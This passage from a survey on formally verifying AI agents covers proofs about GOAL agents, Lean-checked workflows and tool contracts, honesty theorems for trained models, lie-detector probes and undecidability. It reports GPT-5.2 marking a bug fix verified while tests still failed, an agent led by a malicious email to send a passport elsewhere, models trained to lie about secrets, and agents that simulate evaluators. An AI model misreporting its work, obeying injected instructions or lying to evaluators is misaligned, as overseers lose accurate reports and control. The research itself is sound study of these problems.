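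They paraphrase this formula as saying that the agent never believes that something bad happens, which is a weaker claim. An agent with no beliefs about danger satisfies the paraphrase but not the formula, which requires the agent to believe that things are safe. The formula is therefore the better requirement for a cautious robot.

Facts come back in as explicit assumptions. AJPF showed that if the searching robot never believes it sees a person, it eventually believes it has been in every square of a 3 by 3 grid. Dennis and colleagues then added three assumptions:

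- The robot believes it sees a person exactly when they are in the same square.
- The robot believes it is in a square exactly when it is there.
- The person stays still.

An automatic prover for modal logic used these to derive that the robot really does find the person. The proof depends heavily on the second assumption, because the searching robot's program writes the new position into the belief base just before it sends the command to the motors. A robot with jammed wheels would still come to believe it had visited all nine squares.

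AJPF is slow. Yang and Holvoet (2024) report in *Model Checking of vGOAL* that AJPF took nine hours to verify a property that the model checker SPIN verified in 65 seconds. Their approach translates programs in a variant of GOAL into the input languages of faster checkers, and they tried it on a logistics system with three mobile robots. A faster checker still covers only the model it is given, so the result about the searching robot applies to nine squares, and a 4 by 4 grid needs another check.

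### The first attempts with theorem provers

Shapiro, Lespérance and Levesque (2002) made early use of an interactive theorem prover for agents in *The Cognitive Agents Specification Language and Verification Environment for Multiagent Systems*. Their language, CASL, describes systems of agents that inform each other and make requests. CASLve encodes CASL in PVS, a prover for higher-order logic.

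CASL ascribes knowledge to an agent using a possible-worlds relation between situations, and the agent has no belief base. A second relation picks out the futures in which everything the agent wants comes true. The encoding represents formulas as functions from situations to truth values, as a shallow embedding does. In the version of the theory used here, agents can learn new things but never discover that they were mistaken.

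The main theorem that Shapiro and colleagues present is that every CASL program without while-loops or open-ended repetition terminates. The proof assigns each program a length:

- An action or a test has length 1.
- The length of a sequence is the sum of the lengths of its parts, and so is the length of programs running side by side.
- A choice between two programs is as long as the longer one.
- A loop over a list is as long as its body multiplied by the number of items.

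Each step makes the remaining program shorter, so execution can't go on forever. Without a further restriction, however, a program could pick any number n and then perform an action n times. This uses no loop, but the program's length can't be stated in advance. The proof therefore requires every option in such a choice to lead to a program of the same structure.

"Terminates" here means only that the program has no infinite execution. A program that waits for a condition that never comes true also counts as terminating, because it takes no further steps.

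Shapiro and colleagues' example is a meeting scheduler in which personal agents manage people's diaries. The rules of these agents refer to knowledge and goals. For instance, an agent reminds its owner of a meeting if it wants the owner to be there, the meeting starts within fifteen minutes, and the agent knows that the owner doesn't know about this goal. But the theorem doesn't cover the personal agents, because they keep waiting for new requests. Shapiro and colleagues argue informally that the scheduler terminates if time is limited, and they leave the formal proof to future work. The theorem they checked is about the structure of programs and doesn't involve knowledge or goals.

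In 2010, Alechina, Dastani and colleagues used theorem proving to verify correctness properties of agents written in SimpleAPL, a simplified version of the agent language 3APL. Jensen and colleagues consider both this work and CASL too far removed from programming actual agents, because both dealt mostly with specifications. They suggest that so few people followed because model checking was already working well for ordinary software when agent programming became popular, and because the original logics of belief, desire and intention were complicated.

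### What a belief and a goal are in GOAL

Alexander Birch Jensen started closing this gap by formalising GOAL in Isabelle. His 2021 paper, *Towards Verifying GOAL Agents in Isabelle/HOL*, covers the agent's mental state, and his 2022 paper, *Machine-checked Verification of Cognitive Agents*, adds actions and time.

A mental state is a pair (Σ, Γ), where Σ is the belief base and Γ is the goal base. Both contain formulas of propositional logic, which has "and", "or", "not" and "if" but can't quantify over objects. A pair counts as a proper mental state only if the beliefs don't contradict each other, no goal contradicts itself, and no goal already follows from the beliefs. The operators are:

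- B p is true if Σ entails p.
- G p is true if Σ does not entail p and some single formula in Γ does.

A GOAL agent is therefore logically omniscient. Its goals, however, are not closed under logical consequence, because an agent can't have a goal it believes is already achieved. If its only goal is "p and q" and it comes to believe q, then p is still a goal but q is not.

The goal operator also doesn't distribute over implication. An agent can have the goal "if p then q" and the goal p without having the goal q. Jensen proves this with a small counterexample:

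- The belief base is empty.
- The goal base contains two formulas, p → q and p.

This is a proper mental state, since an empty belief base entails neither goal and neither goal contradicts itself. G(p → q) and G p are true because p → q and p are in the goal base. But G q is false, because neither formula entails q on its own. Isabelle checks all of this automatically.

The definition makes sense because an agent may achieve its goals at different times. Suppose a robot has the goals "I am at the base" and "if I am at the base, it is locked". It can achieve the second by being somewhere else. Once it believes it has done so, it drops that goal, and it can then achieve the first by returning to an unlocked base. For the same reason, two separate goals p and q don't imply the goal "p and q". A designer who wants both at once has to write them as one formula.

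### A proof that an agent makes progress

Jensen's example is an agent that has to fetch a block and bring it to a place called the dropzone. It starts in the dropzone with the goal "collect" and has five actions:

| Action | When the agent can do it | What it believes afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| go-room | It believes it is in the dropzone and doesn't believe it is holding a block | It is in a room with a block |
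| go-block | It believes it is in the room, and doesn't believe it is at a block or holding one | It is at the block |
| pick-up | It believes it is at the block and doesn't believe it is holding one | It is holding the block |
| go-dropzone | It believes it is in the room and holding the block | It is in the dropzone |
| put-down | It believes it is holding the block and in the dropzone | It has collected the block |

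Each row gives a Hoare triple {φ} a {ψ}, which means that if φ is true before action a, ψ is true afterwards. If the agent can't perform a, nothing changes, so ψ must already be true.

The theorem to prove is that the agent eventually believes it has collected the block. Isabelle has already checked a general rule that reduces such claims to Hoare triples. A situation φ is certain to lead to ψ if two conditions hold:

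- Every action, starting from φ without ψ, leaves φ or ψ true.
- At least one action, starting from φ without ψ, makes ψ true.

The rule relies on fairness, the assumption that every action gets another turn sooner or later. Take the stage at which the agent is in the room. Let φ be "it believes it is in the room, doesn't believe it is at a block or holding one, and has the goal of collecting one". Let ψ be the same except that it now believes it is at the block. The argument is:

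1. The agent can perform go-block in φ, and afterwards it believes it is at the block. Further triples state what go-block leaves unchanged, such as the belief about being in the room. The goal also remains, because the agent doesn't yet believe it has achieved it. So go-block makes ψ true.
2. The agent can't perform pick-up, because it doesn't believe it is at a block. It can't perform go-dropzone or put-down, because it doesn't believe it is holding one. If any of these gets a turn, φ stays true.
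3. To exclude go-room, the proof needs an invariant: the agent never believes that it is in the room and in the dropzone at once.
4. By fairness, go-block gets a turn eventually. Until then φ stays true, so ψ must come true.

Four similar arguments cover the other actions, and chaining all five gives the theorem.

A user could easily write triples that contradict each other, for example that go-block both does and doesn't make the agent believe it is at the block, and any statement could then be proved. Jensen guards against this by requiring a proof that some rule for updating beliefs satisfies all the triples at once, which makes his framework safer than one that accepts a user's axioms without such a proof. The framework takes about 2,400 lines of Isabelle. The block example takes another 1,100, which is a lot for five actions, and Jensen admits that the proofs can be tedious.

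The theorem makes the strong assumptions that there is only one agent, that only its own actions change its beliefs, and that each action always has the same effect. So the agent has no sensors. When it performs pick-up, it believes it is holding the block, even if the block has slipped out of the gripper. The theorem would still hold for a robot that returned to the dropzone empty-handed and believed it had succeeded. The rescue-robot study is better in this respect because it allows the sensors to report anything.

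Jensen also simplified the original GOAL program considerably before expressing it in the logic, and Isabelle doesn't check that step. AJPF avoids this gap because it runs the agent program itself. However, each AJPF result covers only one program, while the general rule checked in Isabelle applies to every agent that fits the framework.

### Programs around a language model

GOAL agents choose their actions by explicit rules, but many current agents leave the choice to a language model. Developers can still prove properties of the ordinary program around the model, and two systems from 2026 do this in Lean.

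Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lean4Agent*, verify workflows, which are fixed plans that divide a task into steps for a language model. A workflow for fixing a software bug might tell the model to find the cause, write a fix and then verify it. Each step has preconditions, which must be true before it starts, and postconditions, which should be true when it ends. Lean4Agent has three layers:

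| Layer | Question | How it is answered |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | Can the workflow reach every step, and does each step read only data that exists by then? | Proof in Lean before the run |
| Meaning | Do the results promised by earlier steps satisfy each step's preconditions? | Proof in Lean before the run, assuming that the model does its part |
| Execution | Did each step deliver what it promised in this run? | Checks after the run by Lean, Python programs or another language model |

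The assumption in the middle row, LLMExec, is that if a step's preconditions are true, the language model can produce a result that satisfies the postconditions. The usual worries about language models are about whether this assumption holds. Even if it does, a model that samples its output may be able to produce a good result and still produce a bad one.

In one test case, a workflow passed the proofs, but when GPT-5.2 ran it on a bug in the web framework Django, the model marked the fix as verified at the "verify fix" step while tests were still failing. The proof was correct, but LLMExec was false for that step. The third layer detected the problem only afterwards.

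The proofs catch real mistakes in the plan. In one workflow, the verification step needed evidence that an earlier step had gathered, but it ran without access to that conversation. This finding is close to a claim about knowledge, because the evidence was missing from the step's local state and no model, however capable, could have used it.

Workflows that passed also solved more of 50 hard programming problems, averaging 58% across five language models, compared with 43% for workflows that failed. Each group contained only three workflows, so the size of the gap is uncertain. A language model had written the preconditions and postconditions. Wang and colleagues checked 1,460 of them by hand and found 36 mistakes, but correcting these didn't change which workflows passed.

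*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) makes no assumptions about the language model. The agent can act only by calling tools through a program called the Airlock, and it must attach a Lean proof to every call. The Airlock writes the statement to be proved, checks the proof and runs the call only if the proof is correct.

In one example, a travel agency's agent arranges a trip for a family. The contract limits spending to €2,000, requires hotels to be rated at least 7 out of 10, and allows the passport to be sent only to the consulate. The agent tries to book an unrated hotel that pays the agency a commission, and later, after reading a malicious email, it tries to send the passport to another address. Both calls fail because the statements to be proved are false, so the Airlock doesn't have to detect the conflict of interest or the attack.

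The statement for each call is roughly that, in every state that complies with the contract and looks like the present one to the agent, the call is possible and won't lead to a breach, whatever happens while it runs. By the possible-worlds definition, this means the agent knows the call is safe. Logical omniscience causes no problem here because the agent also has to produce a proof. If the call is safe for reasons the agent can't work out, the call doesn't run.

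Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the contract's clauses hold from start to finish for any agent, including a malicious one, under four assumptions:

- The proof checker accepts only correct proofs.
- The models of the tools include everything the tools can actually do.
- The contract starts in a compliant state, and the Airlock's own routine actions keep it in one.
- The Airlock runs as described.

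This theorem is about recorded states, such as how much money the records show was spent. Applying it to the world also requires assuming that the records stay accurate and that the clauses rule out what the parties want to avoid. The clauses could have an ordinary gap, such as requiring a flight and a hotel without requiring their dates to match. Some clauses also depend on an agreed expert, which may be a language model. In the travel contract, such a model rates the hotels, and a cleverly written description might lead it to give a bad hotel a 7.

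Forged approval messages are again the problem for the backup agent. If the contract's model includes forgeries that look real, the agent can never prove that a deletion is safe, but leaving them out makes the assumption about the tools' behaviour false. Ciliberto and colleagues have not yet measured how often agents find the proofs they need in time, so how much useful work an agent could do under such a contract is unclear.

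Lean4Agent proves that a plan's steps are consistent with each other if the language model does what each step requires, and Proof-Carrying Contracts proves that certain actions can't happen whatever the model does. Neither system proves anything about what the model believes or wants.

### Does the label "belief" mean anything?

Someone could object that a theorem about a belief base isn't really about beliefs, since the theorem would still be true if the programmer had given the base another name.

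An agent's belief base does part of what beliefs do, because the agent acts on it. According to Jensen and colleagues, a core principle of GOAL is that agents always derive their choice of action from their current beliefs and goals. If someone deletes "at-block" from the belief base while the agent is standing at the block, the agent performs go-block again instead of pick-up. Anyone can confirm this by reading the program. With a trained network, finding out whether a piece of information affects behaviour requires experiments, such as editing activations.

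This reply justifies calling one list "beliefs" and the other "goals". The two lists have different effects, so swapping them would produce a different agent. An agent drops a goal once it believes it has achieved that goal, for example, but it doesn't drop a belief because the belief matches a goal.

The reply doesn't justify the names inside the lists. The proof doesn't connect "at-block" with blocks, and the agent would behave the same way if the formula were called "at-charger" everywhere. Only sensors and motors can connect the formula to blocks, so Dennis and colleagues had to state their assumptions about sensors and movement separately.

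For an agent built on a language model, even the first half of the reply may fail. The agent might keep a file headed "beliefs", but the model can read "the operator has not approved" in that file and delete the backup anyway. A developer could add an ordinary program that blocks every deletion unless the file contains an approval. The developer could then prove that the agent deletes only when the file contains an approval, but the proof would be of little use if the model could write the approval itself.

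## Honesty in trained models

A developer can check a GOAL agent's honesty by comparing its reports with its belief base. A trained network has no belief base, so developers usually reward answers they judge correct and hope that the resulting model is honest. In 2021 Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described the central difficulty as eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of training a capable AI system to report its beliefs honestly, including beliefs about things its developers can't check.

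### Truthful answers and honest answers

Friedl and colleagues turn ELK into a mathematical problem. They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the one the system considers most probable.

They illustrate the difference with a football referee who relies on linesmen to judge offside. The linesmen are right 99% of the time. If they wrongly report an offside and the referee accepts the report, his call is honest but not truthful. If another referee wrongly believes that his linesmen have taken bribes and overrules a correct report, his call is also honest but not truthful. The first referee lacked the correct information, while the second had it but misjudged its source. A dishonest call can also be true, for example if a referee thinks the player was onside, calls offside to please the crowd, and happens to be right.

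This kind of honesty concerns only a system's best guess. A system that puts the probability that the sun was shining at 51% is honest if it says "the sun was shining", even if it doesn't mention its uncertainty.

### The weather reporter as a causal influence diagram

Friedl and colleagues state their theorems using causal influence diagrams, the graphs of causes and effects that Richens and Everitt also use. The arrows never form a loop, and chance nodes stand for everything other than the agent's decision and its utility. An arrow into a decision node means that the agent sees that value before it chooses. For the AI that answers questions about weather reports, the diagram is:

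| Node | Type | Arrows into it come from |
|---|---|---|
| Y: whether the sun shone | Chance | Nothing |
| M₁, M₂, M₃: measured temperature, rainfall and wind | Chance | Y |
| Q: the question | Chance | Nothing |
| D: the agent's answer | Decision | The measurements and Q |
| U: the reward in training | Utility | The measurements, Q and D |

There is no arrow from Y to D because the agent has no sunshine reading. The developers don't have one either, so their reward can't depend directly on whether the sun shone, and there is no arrow from Y to U. Friedl and colleagues say a variable is latent for anyone who can't observe it. In ELK, "latent" means latent for the developers, whether or not the agent can observe the variable.

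Each chance node has a probability distribution that depends on the nodes with arrows into it, and the agent's policy supplies the probabilities for D. A change in the environment replaces some of these distributions. Reports might start coming from a hotter country, or a wind gauge might jam and always show "no wind". An agent is robustly capable if it has the best possible policy for every such change. If a robustly capable weather reporter's score depends on the actual wind and it learns that the gauge has jammed, it will ignore the gauge and infer the wind from the other measurements.

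Friedl and colleagues define honesty with two diagrams. M\* describes the environment as it is, and Mᴬ describes it as the agent believes it to be. The answer "Y = y" is truthful if Y = y in M\*. It is honest if no other value of Y has a higher probability in Mᴬ, given what the agent observes.

The definitions rest on these premises:

- M\* and Mᴬ contain the same variables.
- The agent is never wrong about what it observes.
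- Every question picks out one variable, and the agent and the developers agree on which one.

The results that use Richens and Everitt's theorem about causal models also require its conditions, such as a single decision that doesn't affect the environment variables the score depends on.

The strongest assumption is the shared set of variables. A network might sort days by patterns of pressure and humidity that don't correspond to "sunny" and "not sunny". Its Mᴬ would then contain no Y, and the definition wouldn't determine which answer about sunshine is honest. Christiano and his co-authors call this ontology mismatch, and Friedl and colleagues leave it to future work.

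### When honest answers are also true

Suppose the agent's observations settle Y, meaning that for every set of measurements that can occur, one value of Y has probability 1 in M\*. Friedl and colleagues prove that above some level of capability, an agent's honest answers are then exactly the truthful ones:

1. Let δ be the most expected utility that the agent loses, under any change to the environment, compared with the best policy.
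2. By Richens and Everitt's theorem, the probabilities in Mᴬ are close to those in M\*, with an error that shrinks in proportion to δ.
3. The agent's probability for Y, given its measurements, is therefore wrong by at most some constant C times δ.
4. The actual value of Y has probability 1 in M\*, so the agent gives it at least 1 − Cδ and gives every other value at most Cδ.
5. If Cδ is below ½, the actual value is the agent's best guess.

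The condition on the observations is hard to meet because it amounts to knowing Y in the possible-worlds sense. A real weather reporter wouldn't meet it, since temperature, rainfall and wind rarely determine whether the sun shone.

Rewarding true answers encourages honesty even without this condition. An agent that gives sunshine a probability of 60% expects a reward of 0.6 for answering "sunny" and 0.4 for "not sunny", so it maximizes its expected reward by giving the answer it thinks is more likely. This works only if somebody can tell which answers are true.

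### An evaluator with predictable mistakes

Friedl and colleagues add a node E for the verdict of the evaluator, the person or program that marks the agent's answers. The agent gets a reward of 1 when its answer matches E and 0 otherwise. The evaluator's mistakes are learnable if, for some observations the agent makes in training, the answer most likely to be true differs from the answer most likely to match E.

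Suppose the evaluator assumes that every warm day was sunny. It then always rewards the answer "sunny" for warm days with heavy rain, although only 20% of those days were sunny. To get the best possible score, an agent must answer "sunny" for those days while believing they were not. Friedl and colleagues prove that whenever the evaluator makes learnable mistakes, every robustly capable agent is dishonest. They call such an agent an evaluation simulator because it predicts the evaluator's verdict instead of reporting its own belief.

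Random mistakes don't have this effect if they are rare enough. If the evaluator knows the truth but marks a random 10% of days incorrectly, "not sunny" matches the verdict on 74% of warm, wet days and "sunny" on 26%, so the honest answer still scores higher.

The theorem depends on the agent being capable enough to know that the evaluator is wrong. A weaker agent might come to believe the evaluator's mistake, and its answer would then be false but honest.

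### The impossibility theorem

Removing the evaluator's mistakes from training doesn't guarantee honesty. Suppose an agent learns to judge whether code is correct, and a human engineer labels every training example accurately. After training, the agent sees code with subtle faults that the engineer would miss. It might say that the code is faulty, or it might say what the engineer would have said, because both policies get a perfect score in training.

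The theorem has four premises:

- The training objective rewards answers that match the evaluator's best guess.
- The evaluator is right in every training distribution.
- The evaluator is wrong under at least one change that doesn't occur in training.
- Training is indifferent between robustly capable agents: for all the developers know, it could produce any agent whose policy is optimal in every training distribution.

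Under these premises, training may produce an evaluation simulator, an agent that always pursues the evaluator's answer, instead of an honest agent. The proof compares the goal of giving the answer that the evidence makes most probable with the goal of giving the evaluator's answer. Because the evaluator is always right in training, the same policies are optimal for both goals. The simulator is therefore optimal in training, and indifferent training may produce it. When the situation changes so that the evaluator is wrong, the simulator gives the wrong answer even though its evidence supports the right one.

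The example is a case of goal misgeneralisation. Friedl and colleagues define this as an agent being optimal for the training objective in training, but elsewhere being optimal for some other objective and doing much worse than it could on the original one. The agent fails even though it has kept its abilities. In the standard example, an agent ran to the end of the CoinRun level after researchers had moved the coin.

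"Impossibility" here means that this kind of training can't guarantee an honest agent. The theorem doesn't show that training will produce a simulator or how likely that is, and the same training may also produce an honest agent. The result depends mostly on the fourth premise, much as Santos-Grueiro's theorem about goals depended on the assumption of identical behaviour. Real training methods probably favour some solutions over others, but nobody can yet show that they favour honest ones.

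### Methods the theorem leaves open

Developers can avoid the theorem's conclusion by making one of its premises false. They could include training cases that the evaluator alone would get wrong but whose answers the developers already know. For example, an engineer could plant a subtle fault in some code and hide it from the colleague who labels the rest. An agent that simulated the colleague would then lose reward on that code. But an agent that simulated a colleague who knew about the fault would still score perfectly, so the problem remains wherever the improved evaluation is wrong. Friedl and colleagues doubt that developers will ever be able to observe every fact they care about.

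Economists have designed payment schemes under which someone who wants the payment does best by answering honestly. These schemes don't solve the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), because a deployed model usually gets no reward for its answers. Its training has to make it honest even when honesty brings no reward.

The most important exception is training that uses the network's internal activations. An honest agent and an evaluation simulator can give identical answers throughout training but compute them differently. If developers could read the agent's best guess from its activations, they could reward answers that match it, which would favor the honest agent. Friedl and colleagues suggest this type of feedback as future work. One risk is that a network might learn to change the activations developers read while still giving dishonest answers.

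### One question in two worlds

Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, prove a different impossibility result. They consider the question "What did Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study conclude about mitochondrial decay?" In world A the study exists, and in world B there is no such researcher. They call a policy honest, with margin ε, if it gives a correct answer with probability at least 1 − ε when the question has an answer, and abstains with probability at least 1 − ε when it has none. They prove that no policy that sees only the question can be honest in both worlds if ε is below ½:

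1. The policy sees the same question in both worlds, so its response probabilities are the same in both.
2. Honesty in world A requires P(correct answer) ≥ 1 − ε.
3. Honesty in world B requires P(abstain) ≥ 1 − ε.
4. A response can't be both a correct answer and an abstention, so these probabilities add up to at most 1.
5. By lines 2 and 3 they add up to at least 2 − 2ε, which is more than 1 when ε is below ½.

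With a margin of 0.1, for example, the two probabilities would have to add up to at least 1.8. The backup agent that saw only a clock also couldn't act differently in two situations that looked the same to it.

The theorem is correct, but its definition of honesty leaves out belief. A model that has no information about Dr. Yamamoto and says so in both worlds is honest in the ordinary sense, yet it fails Mason and Anand's test in world A. The theorem also keeps the policy fixed while the world changes. A model trained in world A might have had the study in its training data, and would then have different weights from one trained in world B. So the result applies best to facts that didn't affect the training data.

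Their other theorem is about training a model that can consult retrieved documents, when its supervisor lacks the resources to check a certain plausible answer. The answer is right in world A and invented in world B, but the supervisor sees the same thing in both, so it gives the same reward. Mason and Anand conclude that no learning algorithm relying on this supervisor can teach the model to give the answer in world A and abstain in world B.

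Mason and Anand formalised both results in 208 lines of Lean, with no gaps in the proofs. The proof of the theorem about two worlds assumes lines 2 to 4 and derives a contradiction by arithmetic. The proof of the theorem about learning assumes, among other things, that the supervisor's observations are the same in both worlds and that each update to the model depends only on those observations. Lean then confirms that the updates are the same. They argue only informally that equal updates mean the model never learns to be honest, and that their definitions fit real language models.

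That informal step is weak. A model could learn to abstain on questions the supervisor can check when its documents contain no evidence, and then apply the same rule to questions the supervisor can't check. The retrieved documents may also differ between the two worlds, and ordinary training updates depend on what the model has read as well as on the reward.

### Confidence and entropy

Mason and Anand also tested what a supervisor can learn from a model's stated confidence and from its internal probabilities. They report AUC, the chance that a signal ranks a random example of one kind above a random example of the other. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. For stated confidence, the AUC was between 0.28 and 0.36 in four model families, so the models tended to report more confidence when they were making something up.

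The alternative signal was entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible next pieces of text. It is zero when the model puts all its probability on one option. On a set of 100 answerable and 100 unanswerable questions, entropy distinguished the two kinds with an AUC of 0.757 across four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters.

The researchers then simulated a supervisor who can check only some of the answers and replaces the fabrications it finds with abstentions:

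| How the supervisor chooses what to check | Accuracy after checking 10% | After checking 30% |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 75.8% | 75.8% |
| By the length of the answer | 79.2% | 87.6% |
| By entropy | 81.7% | 90.2% |
| By entropy, plus looking up citations | 81.1% | 91.8% |

Checking a random 30% would raise accuracy to about 83% at most, so the length of an answer is a useful clue, even though it is part of the text. The inverted confidence reports are also informative, because a supervisor who reversed them would get an AUC of 0.64 to 0.72. The theorems concern the worst case, in which a true answer and an invented one look exactly alike, but in practice many true and invented answers look different.

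Entropy doesn't measure honesty either. The AUC of 0.757 measures how well entropy separates answerable questions from unanswerable ones, and a model can give an honest answer it is unsure of or a wrong one it is confident in. For citations the signal was reversed, with the models producing fake references at lower entropy than real ones. A model that has learned to say "I don't know" also does so with low entropy, so its honest refusals look like confident statements of fact.

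### What would count as a belief in a network

Applying Friedl and colleagues' definition of honesty to a network requires finding out what the network believes. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria, each a matter of degree, for treating something inside a language model as a belief.

The supposed beliefs that researchers read from a network should be accurate, meaning mostly true on subjects where the model ought to know the facts. Otherwise they can't help explain why the model performs well. But true sentences in any list of settled facts share many other properties, such as being easy to verify online, and a probe may be detecting one of those instead. In one case, probes recognised true sentences with over 80% accuracy on a set without negations. After Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital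 of France", accuracy on common facts fell to between 40% and 60%.

Coherence requires a network that believes a sentence to disbelieve its negation and believe its paraphrases. Researchers can test this without knowing whether the sentence is true, for example with the claim that the number of stars in the galaxy is even. However, an internal feature that tracks what most Westerners believe can pass the test almost as well as one that tracks truth. The logics of belief described earlier require perfect coherence, while Herrmann and Levinstein ask only for enough coherence to make talk of beliefs useful.

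**Uniformity** means that the same method of reading a model's beliefs should work across subjects, such as cities, numbers and job applicants. Without it, researchers couldn't trust a probe on the questions that matter most, whose answers they don't already know. Herrmann and Levinstein report weak evidence against uniformity from earlier experiments, in which affirmative and negated sentences about cities seemed to have different truth directions in a network's activations.

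The network should **use** the representation when it produces its output. Researchers can test this by editing activations to push a statement such as "umbrellas keep people dry" towards false. If the model then recommends a newspaper for a walk in the rain, that is evidence of use. If its recommendation doesn't change, the result is harder to interpret, because nobody knows the whole procedure by which the model chooses its words. Accuracy alone isn't enough, as Okcu and colleagues' model showed when it reported that a direction was blocked and then walked into the wall.

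In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) hold that a system has a belief to the extent that ascribing it helps people predict what the system does. This doesn't require an internal representation, whereas Herrmann and Levinstein are looking for a learned state. An ascribed belief is enough to state Friedl and colleagues' definition, but developers who want to train on a network's beliefs have to locate them inside it.

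### Testing a lie detector without knowing the beliefs

Testing a lie detector requires examples of lies, and labelling an answer as a lie requires knowing what the model believes. Smith and colleagues describe three ways these labels can be wrong.

A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may have learned simply to respond to the name, without any aim of misleading her. A model deceives strategically only if it acts because of the effect on somebody's beliefs, as a poker player does when bluffing.

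The model may also be role-playing. One widely used test casts it as a secret service agent with a reason to hide a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro included stage directions about its posture and expression in its answer, which suggests that it treated the prompt as a request for fiction.

Finally, the prompt may change what the model believes. When a prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, Smith and colleagues found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim. Telling it to stop role-playing almost always worked for the characters in the secret service test and similar ones. They conclude that the Qwen prompt had probably changed Gemini's belief about its identity. If so, Gemini's statement "I am Qwen" is false but honest, and a detector should not flag it.

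Behaviour alone often can't settle such cases, because a language model's goals are as uncertain as its beliefs.

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tried to build test cases with better evidence of belief. They trained 13 models that reason openly about a secret and then deny it in their answers. One type believes that the user is a woman. It uses feminine forms when translating the user's sentences into French, but when asked, it says it has no information about the user's gender. On new tasks where the secret mattered, models with a secret about gender acted on it in 60% or 78% of cases, depending on the base model.

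Cooney and colleagues then measured balanced accuracy, the average of a detector's accuracy on lies and on honest answers. Two activation probes and a detector based on output probabilities had scored 0.81 to 0.85 when models were prompted to lie. On models trained to lie, they scored 0.50 to 0.65, where 0.50 is chance. A language model that read both the reasoning and the answer scored 0.82.

That last score is inflated because the researchers kept only lies where the model's reasoning revealed its belief. They acknowledge that this is circular. They must detect a model's belief to confirm that it is lying, so the test excludes lies that leave no readable trace. They conclude that current detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

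### Whose beliefs does a probe read?

Language models can play characters with different beliefs, so researchers who study what a model believes have to choose which character's beliefs count as the model's. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) chose the default assistant's. They counted a claim as a belief if the assistant made it consistently when it had no incentive to lie. They had three models play 15 characters, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician, and tested whether probes still flagged the characters' false statements.

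The probes had an unfair clue at first, because every false statement followed a prompt that set up a character and every true one followed the ordinary prompt. The researchers removed this clue by placing both statements after the character's prompt. In another test, the prompt asked for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and the probe compared "(13)", which is correct but breaks the instruction, with "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. These are some of the AUCs for the model Llama 3.3 70B:

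| What the probe learned from | Different prompts | Same prompt | Correct answers that break an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Answers that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| True and false statements, some given against instructions | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

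The probes in the top three rows had largely learned to recognise obedience, which usually goes together with truth in a model trained to be honest. The bottom row shows von Klinski and colleagues' probe. Its perfect score in the last column is unsurprising, because they designed its training data to separate truth from obedience. Its score of 0.976 with the same prompt is more impressive, because the training data covered only city locations, Spanish translations and chemical symbols.

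Even this result does not separate truth from belief, because the researchers kept only questions that the default assistant answers correctly. Every statement that matches its belief is therefore also true. A probe that detected the assistant's belief would get the same score as one that detected some other feature of true statements, such as being common in reliable sources. Separating belief from truth would require questions that the assistant answers sincerely but wrongly, where honesty and truthfulness differ.

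Beliefs may also change during a conversation. *Not One Belief* (2026) trained a truth probe on a model's first answer, then applied the frozen probe after the user had replied. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's reading moved with the answer the model kept. The reading might reflect a belief that the user's reply had changed, or only which answer the model was now committed to.

### From a probe to a premise

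Developers who want a machine-checked proof that the weather reporter is honest about sunshine could define Mᴬ in Lean as an arbitrary diagram with the right variables and prove Friedl and colleagues' theorems about it. The theorems would hold for every such diagram, but they wouldn't show which one belongs to a particular network. Mason and Anand's theorems don't help here, because their definition compares answers with the world and leaves out belief.

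To apply the definition of honesty to one network, the developers need a function that takes its activations and returns its best guess about Y. They could use a probe, which takes activations and returns a guess about Y. For a small enough network, they might even prove in Lean that the network's answer matches the probe's output for every possible weather report. This would show that two calculations on the same network always agree. It would show that the network is honest only if the probe's output is what the network believes, which the proof would have to assume. The best evidence for that assumption so far comes from questions whose answers the researchers already knew.

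## Limits set by undecidability and self-reference

Even if researchers agreed on what counts as a belief inside a network, so that "this system is honest" became an exact statement about a program, no single procedure could decide correctly for every program whether the statement was true. The argument goes back to Alan Turing (1936) and Henry Rice (1953), and several recent papers present versions of it as limits on AI alignment. These limits matter much more for anyone building a universal verifier than for a developer checking one system.

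### Rice's theorem

Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will ever stop on that input. Suppose a program H could. Someone could then write a program G that runs H on G itself, then runs forever if H outputs "stops" and stops if H outputs "runs forever". H is wrong about G either way, so H can't exist.

A behavioural property depends only on what a program does in response to each input, not on how somebody wrote it. It is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. By Rice's theorem, no procedure decides a non-trivial behavioural property for all programs:

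1. Let N be a program that runs forever and never does anything visible. Assume that N lacks the property. (If N has it, use the opposite property, which is exactly as hard to decide.)
2. Choose a program Q that has the property.
3. For any program M and input w, write a new program that first runs M on w out of sight and then behaves like Q.
4. If M stops on w, the new program behaves like Q and has the property. If M never stops, the new program behaves like N and lacks it.
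5. A procedure that decided the property for every program would therefore decide whether M stops on w, for every M and w, which is impossible.

For example, a program that runs M and then deletes a backup without approval is safe exactly when M never stops. The theorem does not strictly cover claims about what a program stores, but the same construction works for them. A program could run M and then write "the operator has approved" into its belief base, so no procedure can decide for every agent program whether that belief ever appears.

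The theorem rules out only a procedure that gives a correct yes or no for every program. A procedure that sometimes answers "don't know" can still be right whenever it answers yes or no. People can also prove things about particular programs, as in the earlier proofs about GOAL agents and a pole-balancing network. Developers also choose what they build, so they can rewrite a program they can't verify.

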